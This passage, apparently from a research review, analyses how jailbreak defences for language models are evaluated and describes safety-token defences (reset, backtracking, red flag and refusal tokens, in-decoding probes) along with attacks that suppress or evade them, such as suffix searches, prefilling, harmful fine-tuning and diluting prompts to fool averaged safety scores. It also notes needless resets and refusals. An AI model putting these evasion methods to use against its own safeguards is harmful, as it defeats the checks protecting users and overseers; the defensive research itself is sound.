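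Details of the set-up also affect GCG's results, by enough that the difference could be mistaken for the effect of a defence. On Llama 2, Beyer and colleagues found that mishandling a single whitespace token could reduce the attack success rate by 28 per cent. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rate ranged from 71 to 85 per cent across set-ups that a competent researcher might choose.

GCG's objective, which rewards making the model begin with a set agreeable phrase, doesn't reliably track whether the attack succeeds either. A model can produce that opening and then refuse, as Llama 2 did in Gu and colleagues' test of D-STT. A model that normally agrees in different words also looks more robust than it is, because the search must force it into unfamiliar phrasing.

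An attacker can use **reinforcement learning** to train a second language model to write the attacks. The method needs only the defended system's replies and a way to score them. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacking model the methodology section of the paper describing each defence. In each session, the model made five attempts and received the reply and score after each one. The researchers ran 32 sessions per sample and used the scores to update the model's weights. This automates some of the work that Tramèr and colleagues thought testers had to do themselves, but people still designed a scoring function for each defence.

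The scoring function is the method's weak point. Against StruQ, a defence trained to ignore instructions hidden in data, the attacker was supposed to make the model output a chosen term. Instead, it raised its score by repeating a string many times, which worked because language models tend to continue repetitions, so the high score was not meaningful evidence about the defence. Progress can also come late. Against Data Sentinel, early attempts scored uniformly badly until the attacker found a few partial successes and rapidly improved on them. A shorter run would have made the defence look sound.

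Search methods keep a pool of candidate attacks and alter the better ones, without gradients or training. They need feedback that distinguishes a near miss from a complete failure, because if the only feedback is whether the attack worked, the search is little better than random guessing. Nasr and colleagues therefore had one language model write new candidates and another rate each result from 1 to 10. The researchers suspect that results vary a good deal from run to run, so one failed run is weak evidence that the defense works.

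Human testers can invent an approach that no program was set up to look for. Nasr and colleagues held an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The task was prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that an AI agent will read. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but nobody told them whether a defence was running. They adapted to what they observed, without knowing the defence's design, and still succeeded in scenarios where the automated search had failed. But human testing is expensive, and a failure may only reflect the skill or patience of the testers.

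### What makes a test convincing

A failed attack is evidence for a defence only to the extent that the attempt was a good one.

An adaptive attacker has to know the defence in its final form. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified. If the designers change the defence in response to an attack, they have to test it against a new one that takes the change into account. Otherwise they have shown only that the defence stops an attack it was adjusted to stop.

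An evaluation must state how much computation the attack used, and that amount must be large enough that more would not help. In its original evaluation, an image defence that kept only the largest activations in each layer had a reported accuracy of 50 per cent against attacks of 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues ran 100 steps, averaging the gradient over 20,000 random variations of the image at each step, and accuracy fell to 0.16 per cent.

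Testing a defence against only one family of attack can give the wrong answer about whether it helps at all. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a version that had received additional safety training. The success rate of the rewriting attack PAIR fell from 98 to 75 per cent after the training, but that of GCG rose from 36 to 67 per cent. The researchers attribute the difference to the training data, which consisted of attacks in natural language. They ran GCG for only ten steps instead of the default 500, so neither GCG figure measures what a full attack would achieve.

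Testers who use several attacks should count a request as broken if any attack succeeds on it, as Athalye and colleagues recommend for images. Two attacks that each succeed on half the requests might together succeed on all of them, but their average success rate would still be 50%.

An attempt should count as a success only if it produces a harmful answer and the intervention doesn't trigger. Separate totals don't show how often both happen in the same attempt. If 60 per cent of attempts produce harmful answers and the intervention doesn't trigger in 60 per cent, the true success rate could be anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent. The test should also generate answers as the deployed system would. Beyer and colleagues note that most tests always choose the most probable next token, which misses harmful answers that appear in only some runs.

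Testers usually use another language model to judge whether each answer is harmful. Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on more than five million answers, and for some attacks the attack success rates they produced differed by up to 25 per cent. Judges can be especially unreliable on new defences, because these may make a model's answers unlike the judge's training data.

Errors by the judge matter more when an attack makes many attempts. If the judge wrongly labels a safe answer harmful with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in n attempts is

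1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a judge mislabels 1 per cent of safe answers as harmful, an attack that makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of being counted as a success, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. An automated attack can raise that chance by learning which safe answers the judge mislabels. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand for this reason. Beyer and colleagues suggest that anyone proposing a new attack or defence should check about 100 answers.

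To make detectors comparable, Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting how many attacks each one catches when its false positive rate is 1 per cent. One detector in their study could catch 70 per cent of attacks on small colour pictures, but only while also rejecting 40 per cent of ordinary pictures. For language models, the harmless test requests should include some that sound dangerous, such as a question about stabbing a balloon. Beyer and colleagues found that many defences are reported only with scores on general ability, which don't show how often the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

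Finally, the number of requests limits how precisely a test can measure an attack's success rate. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 41.7 to 58.3 per cent. Two defences whose measured rates differ by ten percentage points on a test of this size may be equally good.

### Whether the attacker's budget should be realistic

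Real attackers have limited budgets, and some researchers object to tests that assume unlimited ones. Ehghaghi and colleagues imagine one model that complies with a harmful request on the first attempt and another that complies only on the tenth. After ten attempts, both have an attack success rate of 100 per cent, although the second took ten times as much effort to break. Older fields of computer security measure this effort and call it the work factor. On this view, a defence succeeds if it makes attacks take more effort than they are worth.

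Attackers who can only send queries are often limited by access. He, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fair ASR* that commercial services limit the number of queries and may suspend accounts that keep sending suspicious ones. They gave eleven attacks the same number of queries and found that the ranking depended on that number. With five queries per request, TAP, which uses a second language model to search for prompts, succeeded on 60.5 per cent of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, while Best-of-N, which tries random variations of a request, succeeded on 43.5 per cent. With 100 queries, Best-of-N succeeded on 96 per cent and TAP on 91.5 per cent.

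Athalye and colleagues reply that a defence is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it would take more computation than anyone has, as in cryptography. But they do not think a defence offers that kind of security if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it within a day. Designers also misjudge how much computation attackers can manage. One image defence randomly resized and padded each picture, and its designers dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out an attack of that kind and reduced the classifier's accuracy from 32.8 per cent to zero.

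Limits on queries don't constrain an attacker who can search for suffixes using another model. Ehghaghi and colleagues made suffixes on a model with half a billion parameters and used them on a different model with 8 billion. The suffixes succeeded a modest 15 per cent of the time, but finding them had not required the larger model.

The two sides are largely answering different questions. Testing whether a defence can withstand a determined attacker calls for the largest budget available to the tester. How much the defence protects against ordinary misuse depends on how much effort it takes to break. *Risk Under Pressure* and *Fair ASR* both use a curve of attack success against budget, which can inform both judgements.

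Such a curve still depends on the attack used to produce it. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no attacks adapted to particular defences, and that such attacks would probably lower their estimates of robustness. The effort measured with a generic attack is at best an upper limit on the effort an informed attacker would need.

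## Tokens that make a model discard an unsafe answer

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether an attacker can suppress a learned intervention. They trained two models to use a reset token, built an attack meant to keep the token from appearing, and reported how often it appeared anyway.

### How a model learns to reset

Each training example needs a request, a safe answer and an unsafe answer. Ordinary fine-tuning discards the unsafe answer, because training on it would make the model more likely to produce it, but Zhang and colleagues keep its beginning. They cut the unsafe answer at random points until a separate classifier, Llama Guard 2, classifies the part before the cut as unsafe. This gives the model something unsafe to recognise without teaching it to write a whole unsafe answer before deleting it.

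Training then minimises the average of this loss over the examples:

L = −log P(R + y | x + u) − log P(y | x)

Here x is the request, u the unsafe beginning, y the safe answer and R the reset token, and a plus sign inside the brackets joins two pieces of text. For a model that must avoid the word "purple", x could be a question about mixing red and blue, u "They make purple" and y "They make a colour between the two". The first term falls as the model becomes more likely to follow u with a reset and the safe answer. The second term is ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers. Neither term rewards the model for writing u, so the model learns to recover from an unsafe beginning without learning to produce one.

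After this stage alone, Gemma reset only 2.4 per cent of the time on harmful requests, and Llama 0.2 per cent. The second stage uses direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. In some pairs, the preferred text is an unsafe beginning followed by a reset and a safe answer, and the rejected text is the full unsafe answer. In the others, the preferred text is a safe answer with no reset, and the rejected text is a safe beginning followed by a reset and an unsafe answer. After the second stage, Gemma reset 60.6 per cent of the time on the same requests, and Llama 49.9 per cent.

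Many of those resets were unnecessary. In one example, the Llama model declined a request, reset, and declined again. The training pairs may be partly responsible. The rejected text with the needless reset also ends in an unsafe answer, so a model can learn to avoid the unsafe answer without learning that the reset was a mistake. Zhang and colleagues mention a cleaner pair, in which the text after the needless reset is also safe, but they didn't try it. The models almost never reset on requests unrelated to safety.

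### What the token adds without an attack

The two models were the base versions of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion. Zhang and colleagues also trained a comparison version of each on the same data without the reset token. On 1,033 harmful requests, the Gemma comparison model gave unsafe answers 10.8 per cent of the time, and the version with the token did so 6.1 per cent of the time. For Llama, the figures were 5.2 and 1.5 per cent. Scores on a general test of helpfulness fell slightly for Gemma and rose slightly for Llama. Llama Guard 2 was used both to select the training data and to classify the answers, so any kind of harm it tends to miss would be absent from both the training data and the counts of unsafe answers.

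Even an attacker who completely suppressed the token would not remove all of this improvement. Zhang and colleagues subtracted 20 from the token's logit, which divides its odds by nearly 500 million, so the model should almost never produce it. Llama's rate of unsafe answers doubled to about 3 per cent, still below the comparison model's 5.2 per cent. The training had apparently also made the model's first attempt at an answer safer.

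### The attack on the token

Zhang and colleagues adapted GCG for their attacker, who has the weights but must go through the provider's interface. The search looks for a suffix that makes the beginning of a harmful answer likely, as GCG usually does, and keeps the reset token improbable at every position in that text. This is a two-part objective of the kind described earlier, except that the penalty at a position disappears once the reset token's probability there drops below about 0.0067, so the search can then focus on making the answer likely.

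The third aim is to extend the target. A suffix that prevents a reset during the first line of an answer may not prevent one in the next paragraph. Whenever the model wrote the target text but reset later, everything it had written before the reset became the search's new target.

The budget for each request was up to one hour on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, or about four times the computation of the usual GCG attack. Zhang and colleagues compared this with three attacks that don't take the token into account (prefilling, plain GCG, and AutoDAN, which uses a language model to rework handwritten jailbreak prompts). Because the searches need so much computation, they ran them on a random sample of 200 requests. All figures in the table are percentages.

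| Attack | Gemma: success without token | Gemma: success with token | Gemma: reset rate | Llama: success without token | Llama: success with token | Llama: reset rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 50.4 | 11.6 | 92.7 | 85.0 | 2.6 | 98.9 |
| AutoDAN | 82.0 | 60.0 | 23.5 | 84.0 | 37.0 | 84.5 |
| GCG | 77.0 | 32.0 | 53.0 | 62.5 | 16.5 | 69.0 |
| Adaptive | 82.0 | 27.5 | 34.5 | 73.0 | 21.0 | 36.5 |

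The adaptive attack suppressed the token, reducing the reset rate compared with plain GCG from 53.0 to 34.5 per cent on Gemma and from 69.0 to 36.5 per cent on Llama. But this hardly helped the attacker. The success rate fell from 32.0 to 27.5 per cent on Gemma and rose from 16.5 to 21.0 per cent on Llama, and with 200 requests, differences of that size could be due to chance.

Under the adaptive attack, Gemma did not reset in 65.5 per cent of attempts, but the attack succeeded in only 27.5 per cent, so at least 38 per cent of attempts produced neither a reset nor a harmful answer. For Llama, the figure is at least 42.5 per cent. Under plain GCG, it is at least 15 per cent for Gemma and 14.5 per cent for Llama. In these attempts, the model presumably refused in ordinary words or wrote something useless.

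The search's stopping rule probably contributed to this. The search ended as soon as the model began its answer with the target text and finished without a reset, even if the rest of the answer was harmless. An agreeable opening followed by a refusal would therefore end the search, although the final count would correctly treat it as a failure. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) point out in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* that attacks that aim for a set opening often fail this way.

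AutoDAN exposed a different weakness, that a model can still write a harmful answer after resetting. Llama produced the reset token in 84.5 per cent of attempts, yet the attack succeeded in 37.0 per cent. Only 15.5 per cent of attempts ended without a reset, so in at least 21.5 per cent the model must have reset and then written a harmful answer. The attack prompt and the discarded text stay in the model's input after a reset, so whatever led the model to start an unsafe answer can do so again.

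A provider could prevent this by returning a fixed refusal whenever the token appears, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. That would have capped AutoDAN's success rate on Llama at 15.5 per cent. But a needless reset, which now delays the user by about a second, would become a needless refusal. Users whose harmless requests resemble harmful ones would be most affected.

### Whether the token was hard to suppress or the attack was weak

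Zhang and colleagues conclude that the token is difficult to optimise away, because the search must keep its probability low at every position. There is some support for this, as the models still reset in about a third of attempts after up to an hour of searching per request. The search could get harmful answers from models of this size, succeeding 82 per cent of the time on the Gemma comparison model and 73 per cent on the Llama one.

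The argument that the adaptive attack was weak is stronger. AutoDAN did not account for the token, yet it beat the adaptive attack on both models and left a lower reset rate on Gemma. An attacker can use whichever method works best, so a fair estimate of vulnerability is at least 60 per cent for Gemma and 37 per cent for Llama. The adaptive attack also relied on gradient search, which Nasr and colleagues consider unreliable on text. Zhang and colleagues did not try a natural-language search that accounted for the token.

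Repeated sampling, a much cruder method, did about as well as the adaptive attack. When Zhang and colleagues sent each harmful request ten times, with no suffix and random sampling, they got at least one unsafe answer for 39 per cent of requests from Gemma and 16 per cent from Llama. These tests aren't strictly comparable with the adaptive attack, which used a suffix and a smaller sample of requests. Still, an informed attack with an hour of computing per request should do much better than asking ten times.

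The reset token was easy to suppress in models that had gone through only the first training stage, which trained it weakly. These models had learned to use the token, since they reset in 56.7 per cent of attempts on Gemma and 66.7 per cent on Llama when a harmful opening was prefilled. With a plain GCG suffix, the rates were 2.0 and 4.0 per cent, even though that search did not target the token. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a gibberish suffix interferes with resetting because it is so unlike the training data. The adaptive attack lowered both rates to 1.5 per cent and succeeded on 80.0 per cent of requests to Gemma and 74.0 per cent to Llama, about as often as on models without the token.

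Preference training clearly made the token harder to remove, since reset rates under plain GCG were still 53 and 69 per cent after training. The size of the improvement is unknown because the only attack that targeted the token used a stopping rule that accepted useless answers.

### Repeated chances to fire

Whether a reset is hard to suppress because it can happen anywhere depends on how the provider's software picks tokens. If the reset token has an independent probability q of being picked at each of n positions, it is picked at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

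If q is 0.0067, the level at which the penalty in the adaptive attack disappears, the chance that the reset token appears at least once in a 200-token answer is about 74 per cent. This assumes that the software picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. If it always picks the most probable token, it never picks the reset token, because a token with a probability of 0.0067 is never the most probable one. The same suffix on the same model could therefore fail most of the time with random sampling but work every time without it.

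The penalty suits software that always picks the most probable token. Zhang and colleagues note that the reset token practically never appears in that setting when its probability is below 0.0067. With random sampling, an attacker would need to lower the probability to about 0.0005 at each position, roughly one-thirteenth of that threshold, to keep the chance of a reset to 10 per cent over 200 tokens. For a 1,000-token answer, the probability would have to be about 0.0001.

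In practice, the probability varies by position. It may stay close to zero for most of an answer and jump at the phrase that makes the harm obvious. A single position with a probability of 0.74 gives about the same overall chance of a discard as 200 positions at 0.0067 each, but an attacker who knows where the jump occurs has to suppress the token only there.

Random sampling also gives the attacker repeated chances to avoid a reset. If 26 per cent of runs contain no reset, ten runs have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such run. The attack succeeds only if a run without a reset also contains the harmful answer.

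In tests without an attack, switching from the most probable token to random sampling raised the rate of unsafe answers from 10.8 to 25.2 per cent for the Gemma comparison model, but only from 6.1 to 7.6 per cent for the model with the reset token. For Llama, the rate rose from 5.2 to 14.4 per cent without the reset token and from 1.5 to 2.8 per cent with it. The reset token may help more under random sampling because a model that starts a harmful answer by chance can still reset.

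When each request was sampled ten times, the models with the token gave at least one unsafe answer to 39 per cent of requests for Gemma and 16 per cent for Llama, compared with over 80 per cent and 66 per cent for the comparison models. The token models' single-sample rates were 7.6 and 2.8 per cent, which would have grown to about 55 and 25 per cent over ten samples if every request had been equally risky. The observed rates were lower, which suggests that the failures are concentrated in certain requests, where the model seldom produces the token however many times it is asked. Zhang and colleagues consider the models' safety under repeated sampling far below what users expect.

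A provider could make suppression harder by raising the token's logit. Adding 5 would raise a probability of 0.0067 to about one half. Zhang and colleagues found that raising the logit didn't make the models any safer on ordinary harmful requests, where they already reset often, but they didn't test it against the adaptive attack. The provider could also act on the token's probability without waiting for the token to appear, as with red flag tokens. Either measure would cause more needless resets, and an attacker who knew about it would try to push the probability lower.

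### Tokens that delete only part of an answer

A reset can discard several pages of useful text because of one offensive sentence. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to go back only to the start of the harmful passage. The model writes a special "backtrack" token, copies the passage to be removed, writes a "replace" token, and continues with a safe substitute. Each safety policy can have its own pair of tokens, so an operator can change the model's sensitivity to toxic language, for example, by adjusting the logit of one token.

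Sel, Li and colleagues wrote 100 test answers that begin helpfully and then turn toxic, and prefilled the model's response with the helpful part and the start of the toxic passage. Gemma 2 9B continued harmfully in 52 per cent of cases with ordinary instruction tuning, 45 per cent when trained to reset, and 9 per cent with BSAFE. The comparison with resetting favours BSAFE because its training data had the same form as the test, whereas the resetting model was trained with a method that Qi and colleagues designed for harmful requests. Sel, Li and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows all about the tokens, but they tested only prefilling and left other attacks to later work.

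*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version and includes an adaptive test. The model writes one token for the kind of violation and another for the number of tokens to delete, so it no longer has to repeat the harmful passage. The software keeps a small buffer of unsent text, which lets it remove a short passage before the user sees it.

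Training starts with safe answers into which the researchers have inserted a harmful passage, so they know exactly how much the model should delete and how it should go on. Reinforcement learning follows, in which a second language model judges what the model writes:

- A safe answer earns 1 point, whether the model wrote it directly or corrected itself along the way.
- A harmful answer with no attempt at correction loses 1 point.
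- An unnecessary deletion loses 0.5 points.
- A deletion that was needed but led to a poor or unsafe continuation loses 0.2 points.

The model thus practises correcting the mistakes that it actually makes, and even a failed correction costs it less than none.

After ordinary instruction tuning, plain GCG succeeded on 65.6 per cent of one set of harmful requests and 36.5 per cent of another. After this training, the rates were 4.7 and 4.3 per cent. Sel, Keshava and colleagues then ran the adaptive attack that Zhang and colleagues had designed, and the rates did not change. For a version of the model without the reinforcement learning, they changed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

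This result could mean that the tokens withstood the attack or that the added penalty had no real effect on the search. Reset rates would help to decide between these explanations, but the paper doesn't report them for this test or state the computing budget. The test also reuses an attack that had already done worse than AutoDAN against the earlier defence, and it doesn't include AutoDAN. Researchers ran both adaptive tests on their own methods, and no outside group appears to have published an attack aimed at the probability of a reset or backtracking token.

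Sel, Keshava and colleagues blocked the backtracking tokens entirely and sent the model harmful requests with no other attack. The success rate rose from 1 to 18 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the instruction-tuned model. Blocking the tokens only in the middle of an answer raised the rate from 1 to 7 per cent. Most of this model's protection therefore depends on the tokens. Zhang and colleagues' Llama model depends on its token less, since making the token almost impossible to generate only doubled a low success rate.

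An attacker who can fine-tune the model can make it less likely to produce the reset token, without having to find an input that suppresses it. *MetaDefense* (Jiang and Pan, 2025) tested the reset token on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model in a setting where the attacker uploads harmful examples to the provider's fine-tuning service. The attack succeeded on 13.7 per cent of harmful requests when the attacker asked directly. When the attacker disguised the requests, in ways that didn't target the token, it succeeded on 42.9 to 63.5 per cent, depending on the disguise.

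The provider of such a service runs the training, so it can protect the backtracking tokens during training. Sel, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a BSAFE model on 100 harmful examples, but kept it close to its original behaviour at every position where the original model gave the backtracking tokens a combined probability above 1 per cent. Prefilling attacks on the resulting model succeeded on 7.7 per cent of requests, compared with 80.3 per cent when they protected only the first few tokens of each answer.

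## Tokens that flag an unsafe answer to the provider

A model with a reset token has to learn both when to stop and how to write a safe replacement. With a red flag token, it only has to add one hidden token to an answer it would have written anyway.

### How a model learns to flag its own answer

Refusal training has to move a model from an unsafe answer to an entirely different one. Xhonneux and colleagues argue that such a large change is often brittle and makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. Their training loss for the red flag token has three parts, which the weights a, b and c balance:

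L = a × (−log P(F | x + y₁ … yₖ)) + b × D(rest of the harmful answer) + c × D(harmless answers)

Here F is the red flag token, x is a harmful request, and y₁ … yₖ is the part of a harmful answer written so far. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of the model being trained and those of the original model.

The first part falls as the flag becomes more likely within a harmful answer. Training applies this part at different points in the answer, so the model learns that the flag can come anywhere. For the model that must avoid "purple", the flag might follow "They make" or "They make purple".

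The second part keeps the model's predictions for the text after the flag close to those of the original model, so the answer continues much as it would have without the flag. Matching the original model makes the model neither more nor less likely to write harmful answers, whereas ordinary training on the same text would make it more likely to.

The third part does the same for harmless answers. The original model wasn't trained to use the flag, so staying close to its predictions keeps the flag improbable in these answers and preserves the model's abilities. The three models in the study (Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral v3 and Phi-3.5) stayed almost as useful as before. Xhonneux and colleagues did all the training on a single graphics processor and expect better-chosen settings to improve the results.

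A later version of their paper reports that the flag also works in languages the model doesn't officially support, such as Japanese for Llama 3. It also reports that examples in the prompt are enough to make the model reason about its answer after it writes the flag. The model can then steer away from the harmful content, or correct itself if the flag was a mistake. But attackers also write part of the prompt, and researchers need to test separately whether one could persuade the model that a correct flag was a mistake.

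### Reading the probability instead of waiting for the token

A provider that waits for the flag itself will miss it whenever the software picks another token. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore count an answer as flagged if the flag's probability exceeds a threshold τ anywhere in it:

max P(F | x + y₁ … yₖ) > τ, over all positions k

Their thresholds of 0.001 and 0.01 make the flag much harder to suppress. Suppose the flag would have a probability of 0.9 at some point in a harmful answer. If the software always picks the most probable token, an attacker might only need to lower that probability to just under 0.5 to keep the flag from appearing. To escape a threshold of 0.001, the attacker has to get it below 0.001, which is 500 times lower. In logits, the drop from 0.9 is about 2.2 in the first case and 9.1 in the second.

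Reading the flag's probability also makes an attacker's success depend less on chance, because the same request and answer always give the same verdict. Repeated sampling then helps the attacker only if it produces a different harmful answer on which the flag's probability stays low throughout.

Flagging an answer whenever a single position exceeds the threshold raises the risk of false positives, particularly in long answers. If each token of a harmless answer had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of crossing the threshold, a 1,000-token answer would have a 9.5 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged.

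Xhonneux and colleagues tested whether longer conversations lead to missed flags. They placed 50 harmful prompts after harmless conversations sampled from 50 chats, and tracked the flag's probability throughout the model's answers, with and without a prefilled agreeable opening. The probability did not fall as the conversation grew, even at around 2,000 tokens, although training had used only single exchanges.

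A flag is also easier to score than a refusal because a program can read the flag's probability without a judge, but a judge still has to decide whether the unflagged answers are harmful.

### What the attacks were aimed at

The attack results come from the version of the paper that Xhonneux and colleagues posted in February 2025 and revised in March. The flag stopped nearly all repeated-sampling and prefilling attacks on all three models. It did better than the original models' refusals because it also appeared in harmful answers that the models had not refused.

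These two attacks are easy for a flag to catch. Prefilling overcomes refusal by putting harmful text into the answer, the kind of text the model has learned to flag. In repeated sampling, the attacker keeps sampling until a run in which the model happens not to refuse, but this doesn't make the flag less likely in that run.

An attack that removes the refusal direction succeeded on Mistral and Phi-3.5, but Llama still produced the flag. Xhonneux and colleagues suggest that the attack's many settings or the original models' safety properties may explain the difference.

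Another white-box attack optimised the embeddings, the vectors that represent input tokens inside the model. The attacker can give these vectors values that match no real token, which allows far more freedom than choosing words, but the result can't be typed into a chat window. On Mistral, this attack obtained coherent harmful answers despite the flag. On Llama, it mostly produced incoherent text, so that result is hard to interpret. Xhonneux and colleagues treat both white-box attacks as worst-case checks.

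They did not try GCG, saying it could not break original models such as Llama 3.2 3B. That reason applies only when the attacker needs GCG to overcome refusal. An attacker who can prefill already has a way past refusal, and could use the whole suffix search to lower the flag's probability, without having to balance two goals.

The discussion of these results mentions no attack that penalised the flag. Sampling, prefilling and removing the refusal direction all target refusal. The near-perfect results therefore show that a flag can survive when refusal fails, but not how hard the flag is to suppress. The reset token, by contrast, was tested against a search that tried to keep it from appearing. The failures are more informative, because the flag failed on two models under an attack that wasn't aimed at it.

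### Fine-tuning and reapplying the safety module

Xhonneux and colleagues propose a way to repair a model after an attacker has fine-tuned it on harmful examples through a provider's service. They store the flag training as a LoRA module, a compact set of weight changes that the provider can keep separately and add to any copy of the model. The provider adds the module again after a customer's fine-tuning ends.

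The researchers tested this on Llama 3.2 3B. After the harmful fine-tuning, the model with the reapplied module could still predict the flag in harmful answers. Varying the threshold gave a good range of compromises, but catching more harmful answers still meant flagging more harmless ones. Reapplying the module did not significantly reduce the model's gains from harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics problems.

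They also tried a module from continuous adversarial training, which trains the model to resist optimised embeddings. It gave good protection as well, but it has no adjustable threshold, so the provider can only choose how many times to apply it. The two modules worked well together.

The attacker in this test trained the model to comply before the provider added the module. An attacker who knew about the module could look for training examples that also counteract it. Adding the module last gives the provider an advantage, but a fixed module may not behave the same way on weights that someone else has influenced as it did on the original model.

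### A token in a fixed place

Jain and colleagues built a refusal token, which always comes first in the answer, to let operators adjust how often a model refuses. They assumed that users were not malicious and ran no attacks, but their design clearly illustrates the drawback of a fixed position.

The main test used Llama 3 8B and 1,379 requests, of which 1,000 should be refused and 379 looked similar but should be answered. The first token largely determined whether the model refused. The model refused in 1,019 of the 1,048 responses that began with the refuse token, and answered in 277 of the 323 that began with the respond token.

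An attacker therefore only has to push one probability below the threshold, at one position, and the model will then usually answer. Checking a candidate suffix also takes little compute. Jain and colleagues found good thresholds by running the model once per request and noting which token it would write, without generating the answer. An attacker with the weights could test suffixes the same way. If the token can appear anywhere in the answer, the attacker also needs the text of the harmful answer to test a suffix.

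The fixed token also made the model more consistent. Over five runs of each request, the model either refused every time or answered every time for 87 per cent of requests, compared with 81 per cent without the token. An attacker therefore gains less by resending a request. The result also suggests that an input that suppresses the token will keep working.

Lowering the threshold makes the token harder to suppress but increases mistaken refusals. At a threshold of 0.1, the model refused all the unsafe requests, up from 99.5 per cent with ordinary sampling. It also refused 22.8 per cent of the similar-looking requests it should have answered, up from 13.3 per cent.

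Jain and colleagues also trained a version with five refusal tokens, one for each reason to refuse. Blocking one token had little effect on the other kinds of refusal. The exception was requests that treat the model as a person, such as asking for its investment advice. For these, the model often wrote a different refusal token instead. Overlapping tokens like these could act as a backup, but an attacker would still find all of them at the same position.

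Jain and colleagues mention two possible attacks. An attacker could search, as GCG does, for inputs that make the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing. An attacker could also insert the respond token at the end of the request or the start of the answer, but a commercial service can filter that token out.

In *Safe Transformer* (2026), the model computes one safety bit from the prompt, and the software applies it to every position of the answer. The bit can come from the score at the prompt's last token or from the average score over the whole prompt. Averaging smooths out noisy scores, but it might also let an attacker dilute a harmful request with harmless text. For example, if 20 tokens each score 2 towards unsafe and 60 harmless tokens each score 1 towards safe, the average falls on the safe side.

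A decision made right after the prompt also relies on the least evidence. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) compared the activations of Llama 3.1 8B in harmful and harmless conversations. The two sets of activations overlapped immediately after the prompt, and those at inserted template tokens became clearly distinguishable only as the answer grew. The researchers suggest that prompt-based attacks exploit this early ambiguity.

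Xhonneux and colleagues also trained a version of the red flag that always sits in a fixed position. It did slightly worse than the original against optimised embeddings and equally well against the other attacks on the input. Under fine-tuning, the fixed flag had a much worse trade-off between missed and false flags, and applying its module several times did not help.

This doesn't refute the argument for varying the flag's position, because knowing the position doesn't help an attack that ignores the flag. A fair comparison would use the same search to try to suppress a flag in a fixed position and then one in a variable position. Neither paper makes this comparison.

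### Checks on a half-written answer

Two newer designs prompt the model to check its answer while it is still writing. Both run the check in a side branch, so the check's text never appears in the answer.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, started from the observation that models sometimes add a disclaimer after giving a harmful answer. Their defence, SafeProbing, appends "Note that this is" to the partial answer and measures how strongly the model expects the words "illegal and unethical" to follow. The measure is the average loss over the tokens of that phrase:

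loss = −(1/n) Σ log P(dᵢ | request, partial answer, "Note that this is", d₁ … dᵢ₋₁)

where d₁ to dₙ are the tokens of "illegal and unethical". If the loss falls below 2.0, the software stops the answer and returns a fixed refusal. A loss of 2.0 means that the model gives each token of the phrase a probability of about 13.5 per cent, taking the geometric mean.

The original model writes the answer, and a copy with a little extra training checks it. That training makes the flag phrase more likely after harmful text and less likely after harmless text. The software runs this check at a random 20 per cent of steps. The signal is strongest just after the model writes something unsafe, then fades. If it lasted for ten tokens, the checks would miss it about 11 per cent of the time.

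Zhao and colleagues applied seven existing attacks to 520 harmful requests. On average, SafeProbing raised the share of attacks that failed from 31.0 to 95.1 per cent on Qwen 2.5 7B and from 12.3 to 98.2 per cent on Mistral 7B.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues have the model reconsider its answer at regular intervals, for instance every 100 tokens. The software copies the conversation, inserts the template tokens that normally open an answer, and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software sends the refusal and stops. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the original answer. This method needs no training, but up to 99 tokens can pass between checks, so the model can write "purple" before the next one.

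A second version passes the activations at the inserted tokens to a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of its inputs. The probe was trained on separate conversations and classified more than 99.5 per cent of held-out examples correctly.

To test both versions, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests and used its text to prefill other models' answers. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25 per cent of the time after 100 prefilled tokens, but with the regular checks it refused more than 95 per cent of the time, even after 500. Gemma 2 9B, when trained on answers that turn to refusal, refused 47 to 61 per cent of the time after 500 tokens, depending on the set of requests. The linear probe caught nearly all the harmful prefilled answers on every open model tested, at depths of up to 2,500 tokens. It also cut the average success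 rate of the GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP attacks from over 50 per cent to under 3 per cent.

These attacks weren't adaptive, although the prefills were much longer than those used against earlier defences. The prefilled text was openly harmful, so a longer prefill gave the probe more harmful text to detect. The other attacks were general methods for obtaining an answer. An adaptive attacker would include the check in the search, looking for inputs that make the warning phrase less likely or that move the activations to the harmless side of the probe. A linear probe is easy to attack for someone with the weights, because its gradient is simple to compute. Carlini and Wagner's work on image detectors suggests that detection would fall sharply under that kind of attack.

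### When one input misleads both the model and its flag

The probability that an attack gets a harmful answer past the flag is

P(harmful and unflagged) = P(harmful) × P(unflagged | harmful)

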